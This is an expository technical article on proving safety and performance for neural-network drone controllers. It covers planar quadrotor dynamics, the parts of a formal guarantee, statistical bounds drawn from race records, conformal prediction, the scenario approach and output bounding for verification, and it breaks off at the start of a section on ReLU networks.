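# Safety and performance guarantees for learning-based agile drone control

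## Agile drones, learned controllers and what a guarantee states

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors that steers by changing the speed of each. Agile flight means flying one close to the limit of its motors, at speeds near 100 km/h and accelerations several times that of gravity. The usual test is drone racing, in which a human pilot or a computer flies the drone through a series of gates in a fixed order, as fast as possible, without hitting anything. Human pilots used to win, but neural networks have since overtaken them. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes one that beat three human world champions at a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

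The evidence that such a network is safe is mostly a count of flights and crashes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses demand. A guarantee is a theorem about a controller and a mathematical model of the aircraft, for example that the drone will not hit the floor from any of a given set of starting conditions, in any wind up to a given strength. Control engineers can prove such theorems for simple controllers, but proving them for learned ones is much harder. Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) warn in *Autonomous Drone Racing* that this difficulty may keep some learned controllers out of real use, however well they perform in simulation.

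### Why fast flight is hard

A quadrotor's four rotors all push upward relative to its body, so to move sideways it must first tilt until part of the thrust points in the desired direction. It tilts by running some rotors faster than others. Turning about the vertical axis relies on the propellers' drag torque, which is roughly ten times less effective than tilting, according to *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (Sun, Romero and colleagues, 2021). A quadrotor is also unstable and needs constant correction, unlike most fixed-wing aircraft, which settle down if left alone.

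If a controller demands more total thrust than the motors can produce, all four go to their maximum, and no difference between them is left to rotate the drone. Sun and colleagues point out that this condition, called saturation, can disable attitude control completely. Fast flight makes saturation more likely. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available power at every moment, which leaves none for correcting errors. When Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, had a real drone track such a trajectory, it crashed immediately after launch.

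The most common aerodynamic model assumes that a propeller's thrust grows with the square of its speed and that the body has no drag. Hanover and colleagues list the effects it misses at racing speed: drag and extra lift on the rotors, interference among the rotors and between the rotors and the body, and drag on the body. A full fluid simulation would capture all of these, but it takes too much computation to use for racing. The battery adds further error, because racing can draw more than 100 amperes, which makes the voltage sag and reduces thrust.

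Delays of a few milliseconds also matter. The motors on the MonoRace drone have a time constant of 25 ms, so 25 ms after a new command, a motor has made only about 63% of the change. Camera images also arrive late, by 17 ms in Bahnam and colleagues' simulator. At its top speed of 28 m/s, the drone covers nearly half a metre in that time, and the gates were 1.5 m wide. Correcting for the delays cut the simulated trajectory error from 0.289 m to 0.103 m.

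### The planar quadrotor

The state of a drone is the set of numbers that describe it at one instant. In the standard model that Hanover and colleagues give there are 17: three for position, four for attitude, three for velocity, three for rotation rate and four for the motor speeds. Much of the theory uses a smaller aircraft, the planar quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane and has two thrusts. Its state is $x = (p_x, p_z, \theta, v_x, v_z, \omega)$: horizontal and vertical position, tilt, the two velocities and the rotation rate. With a dot for rate of change, the equations are

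$$\dot p_x = v_x, \qquad \dot p_z = v_z, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega,$$

$$\dot v_x = -\frac{u_1+u_2}{m}\sin\theta + d, \qquad \dot v_z = \frac{u_1+u_2}{m}\cos\theta - g, \qquad \dot\omega = \frac{l}{I}\,(u_2-u_1).$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the thrusts, $m$ is the mass, $I$ is the moment of inertia, $l$ is the arm length, $g$ is gravity and $d$ is a sideways push from the wind. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this model with a mass of 2 kg, an inertia of 0.2 kg m² and arms of 0.4 m. The examples below use the same values.

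To hover, the drone stays level and each rotor carries half the weight, 9.81 newtons. Some papers, such as *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), measure thrust relative to its hover value, so zero means hover rather than free fall. Moving sideways takes longer than the equations may first suggest, because there are four integrations between the thrust command and the change in position. A difference in thrust changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt, which changes the horizontal velocity, which changes the position.

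Saturation also limits how far the drone can tilt. A drone tilted by an angle $\theta$ holds its height only if its total thrust rises to $mg/\cos\theta$. Wei and colleagues cap each rotor's thrust at 26.81 newtons, so their drone can hold its height only up to a tilt of about 68 degrees. At that angle both rotors are at full power, so the drone can rotate back only if one of them slows down, which makes it sink.

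*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) compares a neural controller for the planar quadrotor with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical law that multiplies the deviation from hover by a fixed matrix and takes no account of thrust limits. Over 10,000 simulations, the neural controller brought the quadrotor back to hover from more starting states than the LQR did. The paper offers two reasons. The network can represent nonlinear laws as well as linear ones, and its design included the thrust limits.

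### Controllers and what they compute

A controller and the drone's dynamics together form the closed loop, in which each acts on the other. In discrete time, if the dynamics are $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ and the controller sets $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, the closed loop is the map $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$. Guarantees are about this map, because a controller is safe or unsafe only in combination with particular dynamics.

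The classical tracking controller takes in the current state and one point of a planned trajectory, and puts out four rotor thrusts. In the version that Sun and colleagues tested, it first computes a desired acceleration,

$$a_d = K_p\,(p_r - p) + K_v\,(v_r - v) + a_r,$$

where $p_r$, $v_r$ and $a_r$ are the planned position, velocity and acceleration and the $K$s are fixed gains. It then works out which thrust, in which direction, would produce that acceleration, rotates the drone to match, and divides the work among the rotors. All this is cheap, and the controller ran 300 times a second on board.

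Model predictive control takes in the state and a stretch of the planned trajectory. Each time it runs, it solves an optimization problem to find the sequence of thrusts that keeps the predicted flight closest to the plan without exceeding any motor's limit. It applies the first thrusts in the sequence, then repeats the process. Sun and colleagues had the controller predict one second ahead in 20 steps and ran it 100 times a second. In simulation, both controllers followed all 76 trajectories that were within the motors' power. On 68 that demanded more than the motors could deliver, the predictive controller had about half the position error (0.40 m against 0.77 m, excluding crashed flights) because it could plan around the limits.

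Both methods need a trajectory planned in advance, but a learned policy can work without one. It is a neural network that maps the state or sensor readings directly to commands, and all its optimization happens before the flight. The MonoRace policy takes in 24 numbers describing the drone's motion and the position of the next two gates, and outputs four motor commands, 500 times a second. It has three layers of 64 neurons, with about ten thousand parameters in total.

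Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by trial and error in simulation, guided only by a reward. In Song and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is the distance the drone has gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. A collision subtracts 10 and finishing the race adds 10. The usual precaution against errors in the simulator is domain randomization, varying the physical parameters at random during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation.

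The other way to train a controller is by imitation. In *End-to-end neural network based optimal quadcopter control* (2024), Ferede, de Croon and colleagues computed 100,000 energy-optimal flights to hover and trained a network to reproduce the optimal rotor command at every point along them. Much of the gap between simulation and real flight came from turning forces that their model had left out. They therefore estimated those forces on board and gave the network the estimates as three extra inputs.

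Many policies output a total thrust and three rotation rates instead of motor commands, and a conventional inner controller drives the rotors. A theorem about such a policy has to include the inner controller or assume that it achieves the requested thrust and rates.

Song and colleagues note that nonconvex optimization complicates stability analysis even for model predictive control of a racing drone. A neural network policy has less structure that a proof could use.

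### The parts of a guarantee

Most of the guarantees in this field fit one template:

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{all } d \text{ with } |d(t)| \le \varepsilon,\ \text{and all } 0 \le t \le T:\quad x(t) \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

A guarantee has to specify six things: the property $\varphi$, which describes what the drone does; the set $X_0$ of starting states; the size $\varepsilon$ of the disturbance; the time horizon $T$; the model, meaning the equations that generate $x(t)$; and whether "for all" holds strictly or is replaced by a probability. Calling a controller "certified" means little until all six are known, as the theorem that Wei and colleagues prove for the planar quadrotor shows.

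Their property is that the drone returns to a neighbourhood of hover and stays there, with no time limit. It covers only starting states near hover, far from racing conditions: at most 0.4 m from the target sideways and 0.3 m vertically, a tilt of at most 0.3 radians (17 degrees), and a speed of at most about one metre per second.

The wind is weaker still. It can vary in any way over time, but the acceleration it causes may not exceed 0.003 m/s². Sun and colleagues' drag coefficient for their 0.75 kg drone implies a deceleration of about 0.35 m/s² when it moves through still air at one metre per second, more than a hundred times as much. The planar quadrotor is only one of six systems on which Wei and colleagues test a general method, but anyone who reads only that the controller is robust to wind will expect it to handle much stronger wind than this.

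In the model, each thrust can range from −7.19 to 26.81 newtons, which is 17 newtons either side of the hover value. A negative thrust pushes the drone downwards. The rotors on the real drone in the experiments of Sun and colleagues had a range of 0 to 8.5 newtons. A proof that used negative thrust would be correct for the model's equations but would not apply to that drone.

Wei and colleagues prove their result for every start in the set and every permitted wind. A weaker guarantee holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also assumes a distribution for the starts and disturbances, and it no longer applies if the real ones come from a different distribution.

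A guarantee does not apply outside its starting set, though the drone may still fly well there. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that its controller stabilized a planar quadrotor from most starting states in a box much larger than the certified region. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) presents a harder case, using a drone model with ten state variables. Some simulated flights that began inside the verified region left it before the controller brought them back. While they were outside, the simulations showed good behaviour that had not been proven.

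### Safety, stability and performance

A safety property forbids something. Put a floor 0.3 m below the planar quadrotor's target, a ceiling 0.3 m above it and a wall 0.4 m to each side, and ask for five seconds without a collision:

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0,\ |d(t)| \le 0.003,\ 0 \le t \le 5:\quad |p_x(t)| \le 0.4 \ \text{ and } \ |p_z(t)| \le 0.3.$$

A performance property demands that something happen well enough or soon enough. Here the drone must be within a distance of 0.05 of hover after two seconds, and remain there:

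$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0,\ |d(t)| \le 0.003,\ t \ge 2:\quad \lVert x(t)\rVert \le 0.05.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of all six state variables.

Stability falls between the two. It requires a drone that starts near hover to stay near it and eventually return to it, with no deadline. Under a persistent wind the drone cannot return exactly, so the guarantee is instead that it ends up in a small ball around hover. Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A drone whose path to hover passes through the floor can be stable but is not safe, while one that swings between the walls forever without touching them is safe but not stable. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) presents a learned controller for aggressive trajectories and guarantees its stability. The paper demonstrates the controller's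 accuracy on those trajectories but does not guarantee it.

Many papers report tracking error, the distance between the drone and its planned path. A bound on this error can support a guarantee of either safety or performance. If the error never exceeds 20 cm and the path leaves at least 30 cm between the drone's outer edge and every obstacle, the drone will not hit any of them. The same bound means that the drone flies fast if the planned path is fast.

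A safety guarantee is useful only together with a statement of what the drone can still do, because safety is easy to achieve if the drone has to do nothing else. A drone that never takes off, for example, will never hit a gate. In the planar model, which has no ground to rest on, the equivalent is a drone that hovers at the target and never goes anywhere else. The same trade-off appears in less extreme cases. Song and colleagues report that earlier researchers flew a predictive controller round their track without a failure by keeping its thrust below what the motors could deliver. That controller took 6.12 seconds a lap, while the learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds and succeeded in 85% of its flights.

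Such statements are seldom proved. In Wei and colleagues' paper, the proved and measured results differ widely, even for hovering. From 200 sampled starts, their controller settled to within 0.05 of hover in 1.95 seconds on average, compared with 4.81 seconds for the LQR. This doesn't establish the performance property above, because some starts may take longer than the average and the rest of the set is untested. Their proof shows that the drone approaches hover only while it is more than 0.12 away, so it can't guarantee that the drone reaches a ball around hover with a smaller radius. It does give a time limit for reaching its own, larger ball. That limit is the distance to go, in a suitable measure, divided by the slowest rate of progress anywhere in the region, so it is valid but usually far longer than the drone needs.

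Guarantees are even harder to obtain for racing. The task is to minimize the finishing time $t_N$ subject to the dynamics, the thrust limits and the order of the gates, and no computer can solve this problem during flight. Planning in advance with the full model takes hours, and the resulting trajectory is optimal only for the model. The real drone's fastest possible lap is unknown, as Song and colleagues concede, so nobody can prove that a policy comes within a given margin of it. Reinforcement learning does not provide a guarantee either, because it maximizes the average reward over its training conditions and does not bound the worst case.

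Another, simpler reason is that a safety proof can rely on pessimistic assumptions. If the drag is uncertain, the proof can use the worst value and still succeed, provided the drone keeps some distance from the walls. The same pessimism in a lap-time proof gives a slow lap, and a racing drone has little margin to spare.

### Sound, complete, over-approximate

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a closed loop or a network. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the model. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A verifier is complete if, for every network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. The one Li and colleagues describe can return "verified", "falsified" or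 "unknown".

The "unknown" usually comes from over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every true outcome and possibly others. For example, if the planar quadrotor's tilt $\theta$ varies between −0.3 and 0.3 radians and the controller always sets the total thrust to $mg/\cos\theta$, the vertical acceleration is exactly zero. Bounding the thrust and the cosine separately gives ranges of 19.62 to 20.54 newtons and 0.955 to 1. Multiplying the extremes then gives a vertical acceleration between −0.44 and 0.46 m/s².

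The true value is inside that range, so the bound is sound. It is loose because the calculation ignores the link between thrust and tilt, and it gets looser over time. For a drone that starts 0.3 m above the floor with no vertical speed, the computed range of heights reaches the floor within 1.2 seconds, although the drone stays at the same height. A verifier that relied on this bound could not prove the safety property, even though the property holds. It might even report a collision that cannot happen, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a spurious counterexample.

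Researchers accept this loss of precision because over-approximation is fast. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys sound methods and describes some of them as giving up completeness for speed. Dividing the range of tilts into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately recovers some of the lost precision, but there are then more pieces to check.

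## What flight records and statistical bounds establish

Race results are the most direct evidence of how often a learned policy crashes at full speed. The first substantial record comes from Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs that raced three human champions using only onboard sensors and computing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report 25 three-lap races on an indoor track with seven gates.

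| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift | Lost by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. In two of its ten losses it was slower. The other eight were collisions, four with a gate and four with the opponent's drone, so Swift lost about a third of its races by hitting something. It may have crashed more often, because the rules let a drone carry on after a crash if it could still fly, and if neither drone finished, the one that had got further won.

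The crash rate also depends on what Swift was trained to do. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift has no information about its opponent and always flies for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may therefore risk too much when ahead and too little when behind.

MonoRace, the drone from Delft University of Technology, raced in April 2025 on a track and an airframe that the organisers had chosen. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, at up to 100 km/h, and won three knockout heats in a row against human champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first win by an autonomous drone over a human pilot at an international competition, because Swift had raced in a laboratory setting. The results that Bahnam and colleagues reproduce list no finishing time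 for any of the three humans in the heats they lost to MonoRace, and none for MonoRace in the final, so MonoRace completed two of its three winning runs.

In January 2026, however, at the second season of the same championship, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to DroneLife (2026), the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

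### Speed against reliability

The Delft team trained six networks of the same small size during the 2025 competition. Each is named after its fastest real run in whole seconds, from M16 to M23. The team made some of them cautious by adjusting the training conditions. In the simulator, the drone is a single point that must pass through a gate much smaller than the real 1.5 m opening. M23 trained on openings of 0.40 m and M16 mostly on openings of 0.55 m. A policy trained on a smaller opening keeps more distance from the frame of a real gate. For the slower policies, the team also capped the reward for progress, which reduced the incentive to fly faster.

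M23 was the most reliable of the six, succeeding in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). M17, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, succeeded in five of seven.

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every physical parameter by up to 30%. The simulated finishing times were close to the real ones. The simulation predicted crash rates less well, because it does not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. All six networks succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated runs, so the team had little basis for deciding from these results which networks to trust.

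### How much 43 flights can show

An observed success rate of 88.4% is an estimate of the true rate, meaning the fraction of successes over an endless series of such flights. The exact binomial interval shows how far apart the two might be. Its lower end $p_L$ is the true rate at which 38 or more successes in 43 flights would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which 38 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

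$$\sum_{k=38}^{43}\binom{43}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{43-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{38}\binom{43}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{43-k}=0.025.$$

Solving these gives an interval from 75% to 96%, so the flight record is compatible with M23 crashing as often as one flight in four or as rarely as one in 26.

For M17, the same calculation gives 29% to 96%. This interval contains all of M23's, so the flight counts alone are not enough to conclude that the faster network is less reliable. It probably is, given how the team trained it, but that is an engineering judgement.

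A record without failures also has limited force. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ for which this chance is below 5% are implausible, which leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show with 95% confidence that a drone fails in fewer than 1% of flights, a team needs 299 flights without a failure. The team from the Korean institute KAIST, which competed at the same event, had 30 to 60 minutes a day on the track in the ten days before it. Its paper, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes a single complete two-lap run as a significant achievement.

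Establishing the failure rates that matter for aviation takes even more flights. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million flights without a failure, or about 19 months of nonstop flying at MonoRace's pace. Simulation can reach numbers on this scale. One learned controller for a 12-state quadrotor has no formal proof but completed a million simulated flights without a failure. By the same rule, it fails in at most about three flights per million under the simulator's conditions.

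### Where racing breaks the assumptions

These formulas assume independent trials, the same distribution of conditions for every trial, and a policy fixed before the first trial, but none of these assumptions holds in racing.

Two of M17's seven flights crashed, both because an accelerometer overloaded in hard turns. The team then changed the software that handles such overloads, and all three flights with the change succeeded. The overall record of five successes in seven flights therefore combines results from two different systems. The improved system's three successes in three flights are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

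Crashes also alter the aircraft, so a flight after a crash is not an independent repetition of the one before it. MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible mount whose angle shifted after impacts and repairs. The team would then fly one of its safer networks around the track and use the images to recalibrate.

M23 has the best record of six networks, and selecting it for that reason introduces an upward bias that no interval for a single network corrects. If all six had a true success rate of 80% and each flew 43 times, the best record among them would average nearly 88%, almost what M23 achieved. M23's record may also be biased downward if the team used it for test flights on freshly repaired drones. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its mishaps to development or hardware. Leaving those out would give a higher figure, but it would measure the network's reliability on a sound aircraft rather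 than the chance that the drone gets round the track.

Each round of the time trial for autonomous drones consisted of two 15-minute slots, and only the best result counted, which gave teams a strong incentive to take risks. Azhari and colleagues report numerous crashes as a result. In the second slot of the final, they raised their own drone's peak reference speed to 14 m/s, which they had never tested. The drone flew its first lap a second faster than in the run that earned third place, then hit the 12th gate. Best times from such an event contain almost no information about crash rates, because a crash doesn't worsen a team's result once it has recorded a good time.

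Conditions may also change unintentionally. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* describes a team that moved its software to a drone the organisers had built to the same specification. Manual flights worked, but the sensor delays varied too much, and the drone crashed in a test of autonomous flight. The presence of other drones also changes the conditions. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in a race of four autonomous drones it caught up with a slower one and flew into it. Azhari and colleagues report that two of the eight drones in that event's two groups of four finished.

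Statistical bounds are easier to justify in simulation, where researchers can freeze the policy, draw every start and gust independently from one known distribution, and repeat the flight as many times as they need. The resulting bound is valid for the simulator. Whether it also holds for real flights depends on how well the simulator reproduces the causes of real crashes, which was the weakest part of MonoRace's simulator.

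### Conformal prediction

Success counts record only whether each flight succeeded. Conformal prediction instead uses a measurement from each flight, such as the drone's largest distance from its planned path, to compute a bound that has a chosen probability of holding for the next flight.

The procedure is short. First, fix the policy and choose a score, one number per flight, where higher means worse. Next, make $n$ calibration flights under the conditions of interest and sort their scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. Then take the score at position

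$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. If $k$ is at most $n$, the next flight's score $s_{\text{new}}$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\,s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The proof relies on symmetry. If all $n+1$ flights arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any place when they are ranked by error. With 43 calibration flights, the 44th has a one in 44 chance of having the largest error. This result holds for any drone dynamics and any number of neurons in the policy, and it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

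For 43 flights and a level of 95%, $k$ is 42, so the bound is the second-largest recorded error. The highest level that 43 flights can support is 43/44, or 97.7%. A level of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 flights.

The 95% is an average over two sources of luck, the new flight and the calibration flights. A team that happened to draw 43 easy flights will have a bound that is too low and will go on using it. The chance that the true failure rate of a given bound exceeds $\delta$ is

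$$\beta=\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{n-i}.$$

In the example, with $n=43$ and $k=42$, there is about a 6% chance that more than one future flight in ten will exceed the bound. This second probability matters to an engineer who certifies a single drone from a single set of tests, because the averages hold only over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

### The scenario approach

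Engineers often need more than a single number, such as a box that contains the drone's position two seconds after the start or a set of controller gains that keeps the drone away from the walls. The scenario approach fits the box or the gains to random samples and bounds the probability that the result will fail on a new sample.

Take the planar quadrotor and a box in its vertical plane. The box has four adjustable quantities, the positions of its left, right, lower and upper sides. Draw $n$ scenarios, each a random start together with a random history of wind, and simulate them. Then find the box with the smallest total width and height that contains all $n$ positions. Different random scenarios would have given a different box, so its true failure rate is itself random. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, if the optimization problem is convex and has $d$ adjustable quantities,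 the chance $\beta$ that the failure rate exceeds $\delta$ satisfies

$$\beta \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{n-i}.$$

This formula relates the sample size $n$, the error $\delta$ and the confidence $1-\beta$. With one adjustable quantity ($d=1$), the sum reduces to $(1-\delta)^n$, as in the calculation for a record without failures. With $d=n-k+1$, the formula matches the expression for conformal prediction.

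Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 scenarios for one adjustable quantity, 473 for two, and 773 for the four sides of the box. The number of scenarios grows slowly with confidence, so reducing $\beta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the number for the box only to about 2,100. It grows much faster as the allowed failure rate falls, because $n$ is proportional to $1/\delta$.

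The same scenarios can be used to fit the box and to certify it, so no separate test set is needed. However, the theorem requires a convex problem, which roughly means one with no local optima where a solver could get stuck. Training a neural network is not convex. Even if the theorem applied, a policy with ten thousand parameters, like MonoRace's, would need more than a million scenarios to bound its failure rate at 1%. It is more practical to freeze the policy first and use scenarios only to fit something with few parameters around its behaviour.

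### A 12-state quadcopter at 99.99%

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) applies conformal prediction to whole flights of a simulated quadcopter. Random noise disturbs all 12 of the quadcopter's state variables: three each for position, velocity, attitude angle and rotation rate. The goal is to compute a tube through state space that contains an entire new flight with probability 99.99%.

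Hashemi and colleagues train small neural networks on simulated flights to predict the state at each time step from the starting state, because a tube drawn directly around the sampled flights would have to allow for every start at once. These surrogate networks are simple enough for a verification tool to compute the set of their outputs over all permitted starts. The method then measures the surrogates' errors on new simulated flights and widens the computed set to cover them.

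Conformal prediction determines how much to widen it. For each calibration flight, the method collects the prediction errors in all 12 variables at every time step, divides each by the largest such error in the training flights, and keeps the largest ratio. Because this score covers all variables and time steps, its bound applies to the entire flight. Separate bounds for each time step would give a weaker guarantee over the whole flight, because any one of them could fail.

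The "PCA" in the title is principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. An earlier version of the method widened the set by a box centred on zero error, with sides parallel to the axes of the state variables. If errors in position and velocity tend to occur together, most of that box is empty. Shifting and rotating the box to fit the errors makes it smaller while keeping the same probability that it contains them.

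In the first experiment, the quadcopter hovers at a fixed height for five seconds. The method divides this time into 100 steps and uses a separate network for each. Hashemi and colleagues used 42,000 flights for training and another 20,000 for calibration. The formula for $k$ gives position 19,999, so the width of the tube depends on the second-worst calibration flight. In the second experiment, the quadcopter visits a sequence of goals, and the tube covers 4,501 steps of one millisecond each. Both tubes have the 99.99% level.

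That level is an average over calibration sets, and the guarantee for any one tube is weaker. For 20,000 flights and position 19,999, the expression for $\beta$ gives 95% confidence that the tube fails in at most 2.4 flights per 10,000, whereas the nominal level allows one.

The method can also allow for a difference between simulation and reality. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of the score, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. The position to use becomes

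$$k^*=\left\lceil (n+1)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)(1-\delta+\tau)\right\rceil, \qquad k^*\le n.$$

The condition $k^* \le n$ requires $1-\delta+\tau$ to be below 1. At a level of 99.99%, $\tau$ must be smaller than 0.01%, even with unlimited flights. Both quadcopter experiments set $\tau$ to zero, which assumes that real flights follow the simulator's distribution exactly.

Hashemi and colleagues tested a nonzero shift on a different system, a powertrain model with 27 state variables. Raising the covariance of its noise by 20% changed the distribution of the score by at most 4%. To guarantee 95% under that shift, they had to choose a bound that covers 99% of the simulated runs. With $\tau$ at 4%, no number of runs could support a guarantee above 96%, so a modest change in noise that any real drone would encounter is enough to rule out a 99.99% guarantee.

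### Estimating the worst case from extremes

Both techniques bound the fraction of flights that fail. *SCORE*, by Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), instead addresses the worst case by estimating a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system converges to its target.

The classical way to establish such a region uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If $V$ falls at every state where $V(x)\le\rho$, except the target itself, every trajectory that starts in that region stays there and converges to the target. Proving this means showing that the maximum of the rate of change $\dot V$ over the region is negative, with a small neighbourhood of the target treated separately because $\dot V$ approaches zero there. Computing that maximum exactly becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows.

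SCORE searches for it at random. Many independent searches start at scattered states and climb towards higher values of $\dot V$, with added noise so that they do not all stop at the nearest peak. If any search finds a positive value, the region fails at once. If none does, the method groups the searches into blocks and keeps the highest value from each block. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts the shape of the distribution of these block maxima. Under the method's assumptions that distribution has a finite upper end,

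$$z^*=\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}, \qquad \xi<0,$$

where $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ are the fitted location, scale and shape. This end point is the estimate of the true maximum. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an upper confidence limit, and the method accepts the region if that limit is negative and the fitted curve matches the data. It then tries a larger or smaller $\rho$ until it has found the largest region that passes.

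Zanotta and colleagues compared SCORE with an exact algebraic method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test problem with two state variables. Given the same Lyapunov function, the exact method certified 95% of the true region and SCORE certified 83% at a confidence level of 99%. With a simpler Lyapunov function of its own, SCORE certified 37%. On a family of linear systems with a ten-minute limit, the exact methods handled at most 20 state variables, while SCORE completed its procedure with 500 at a nominal level of 99.99%. A quadrotor has 12 to 17 state variables, well below 500, but the experiment did not test one. Because the eigenvalues of a linear system's matrix directly determine its stability, the experiment shows that SCORE is fast but not whether it would find a small hidden violation in a strongly nonlinear system.

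The estimate of the end point also relies more on extrapolation as the number of state variables, $N$, grows. For an ordinary rounded peak in $N$ dimensions, the theory gives $\xi=-2/N$, so the end point lies at $\mu+\sigma N/2$. That is one scale unit beyond the location of the block maxima with two state variables, six units with 12, and 250 units with 500. When $N$ is large, a small error in $\xi$ moves the estimate a long way.

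The confidence level also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The searches must have run long enough that their results no longer depend on where they started, and the maximum must be an isolated peak of regular shape. If $\dot V$ is positive only on a narrow spike that no search comes near, the block maxima will look normal and the fit will pass. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a conditional statistical certificate.

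### Chosen worst cases and changed winds

A bound on the fraction of flights that fail does not limit where the failures occur. Suppose that the planar quadrotor crashes only from one corner of its starting set, where each of the six state variables is in the worst tenth of its range. A uniformly random start has a $0.1^6$, or one in a million, chance of being in that corner. A test of 20,000 random flights would have a 98% chance of never starting there, and the conclusion that at least 99.99% of flights are safe would be correct. With 12 state variables, the probability of starting in such a corner is one in a trillion.

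A failure rate measured from random starting states may not apply to a race, where the course determines which states the drone reaches. On every lap, the same turn could put the drone in the small region of states where its controller fails. Anyone who can choose the start or time a gust can cause a one-in-a-million failure at will. More sampling helps little, because the number of flights needed to find that region grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wei and colleagues' theorem for the planar quadrotor avoids this problem because it covers every start in its set and every permitted wind, however unlikely.

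A change in the wind also invalidates the bound. If each calibration flight has a steady wind drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 m/s, and the wind on a later day is 3 m/s, the two wind distributions do not overlap. Their total variation distance $\tau$ is therefore 1, the largest possible value, and the corrected formula gives no bound at any level or sample size.

The tracking errors may differ much less than the winds do, because a good controller corrects for most of a steady wind. In that case the true $\tau$ for the score is small, and the old bound may nearly hold. But the flights at 2 m/s do not show this. To check, a team can either fly again at 3 m/s or use the equations of motion to predict how the drone and its policy respond to the stronger wind.

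## Bounding a neural network's output over a whole set of inputs

A proof has to cover every state in a set, including the infinitely many that nobody has simulated. Most proofs for learned controllers depend on taking a range for each input of the policy and computing a range that contains every command the policy can issue for those inputs. The input ranges together form a box with one dimension for each input.

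Such a range can be enough to answer simple questions. For example, a box might contain all states in which the planar quadrotor is level and within 0.1 m of the floor. If the lower bound on total thrust over that box exceeds the drone's weight, the policy accelerates the drone upwards from every state in it.

The exact range runs from the network's minimum over the box to its maximum. Finding it is NP-complete in general (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*), so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation and tighten it where necessary.

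### Intervals and the dependency problem

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$ and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

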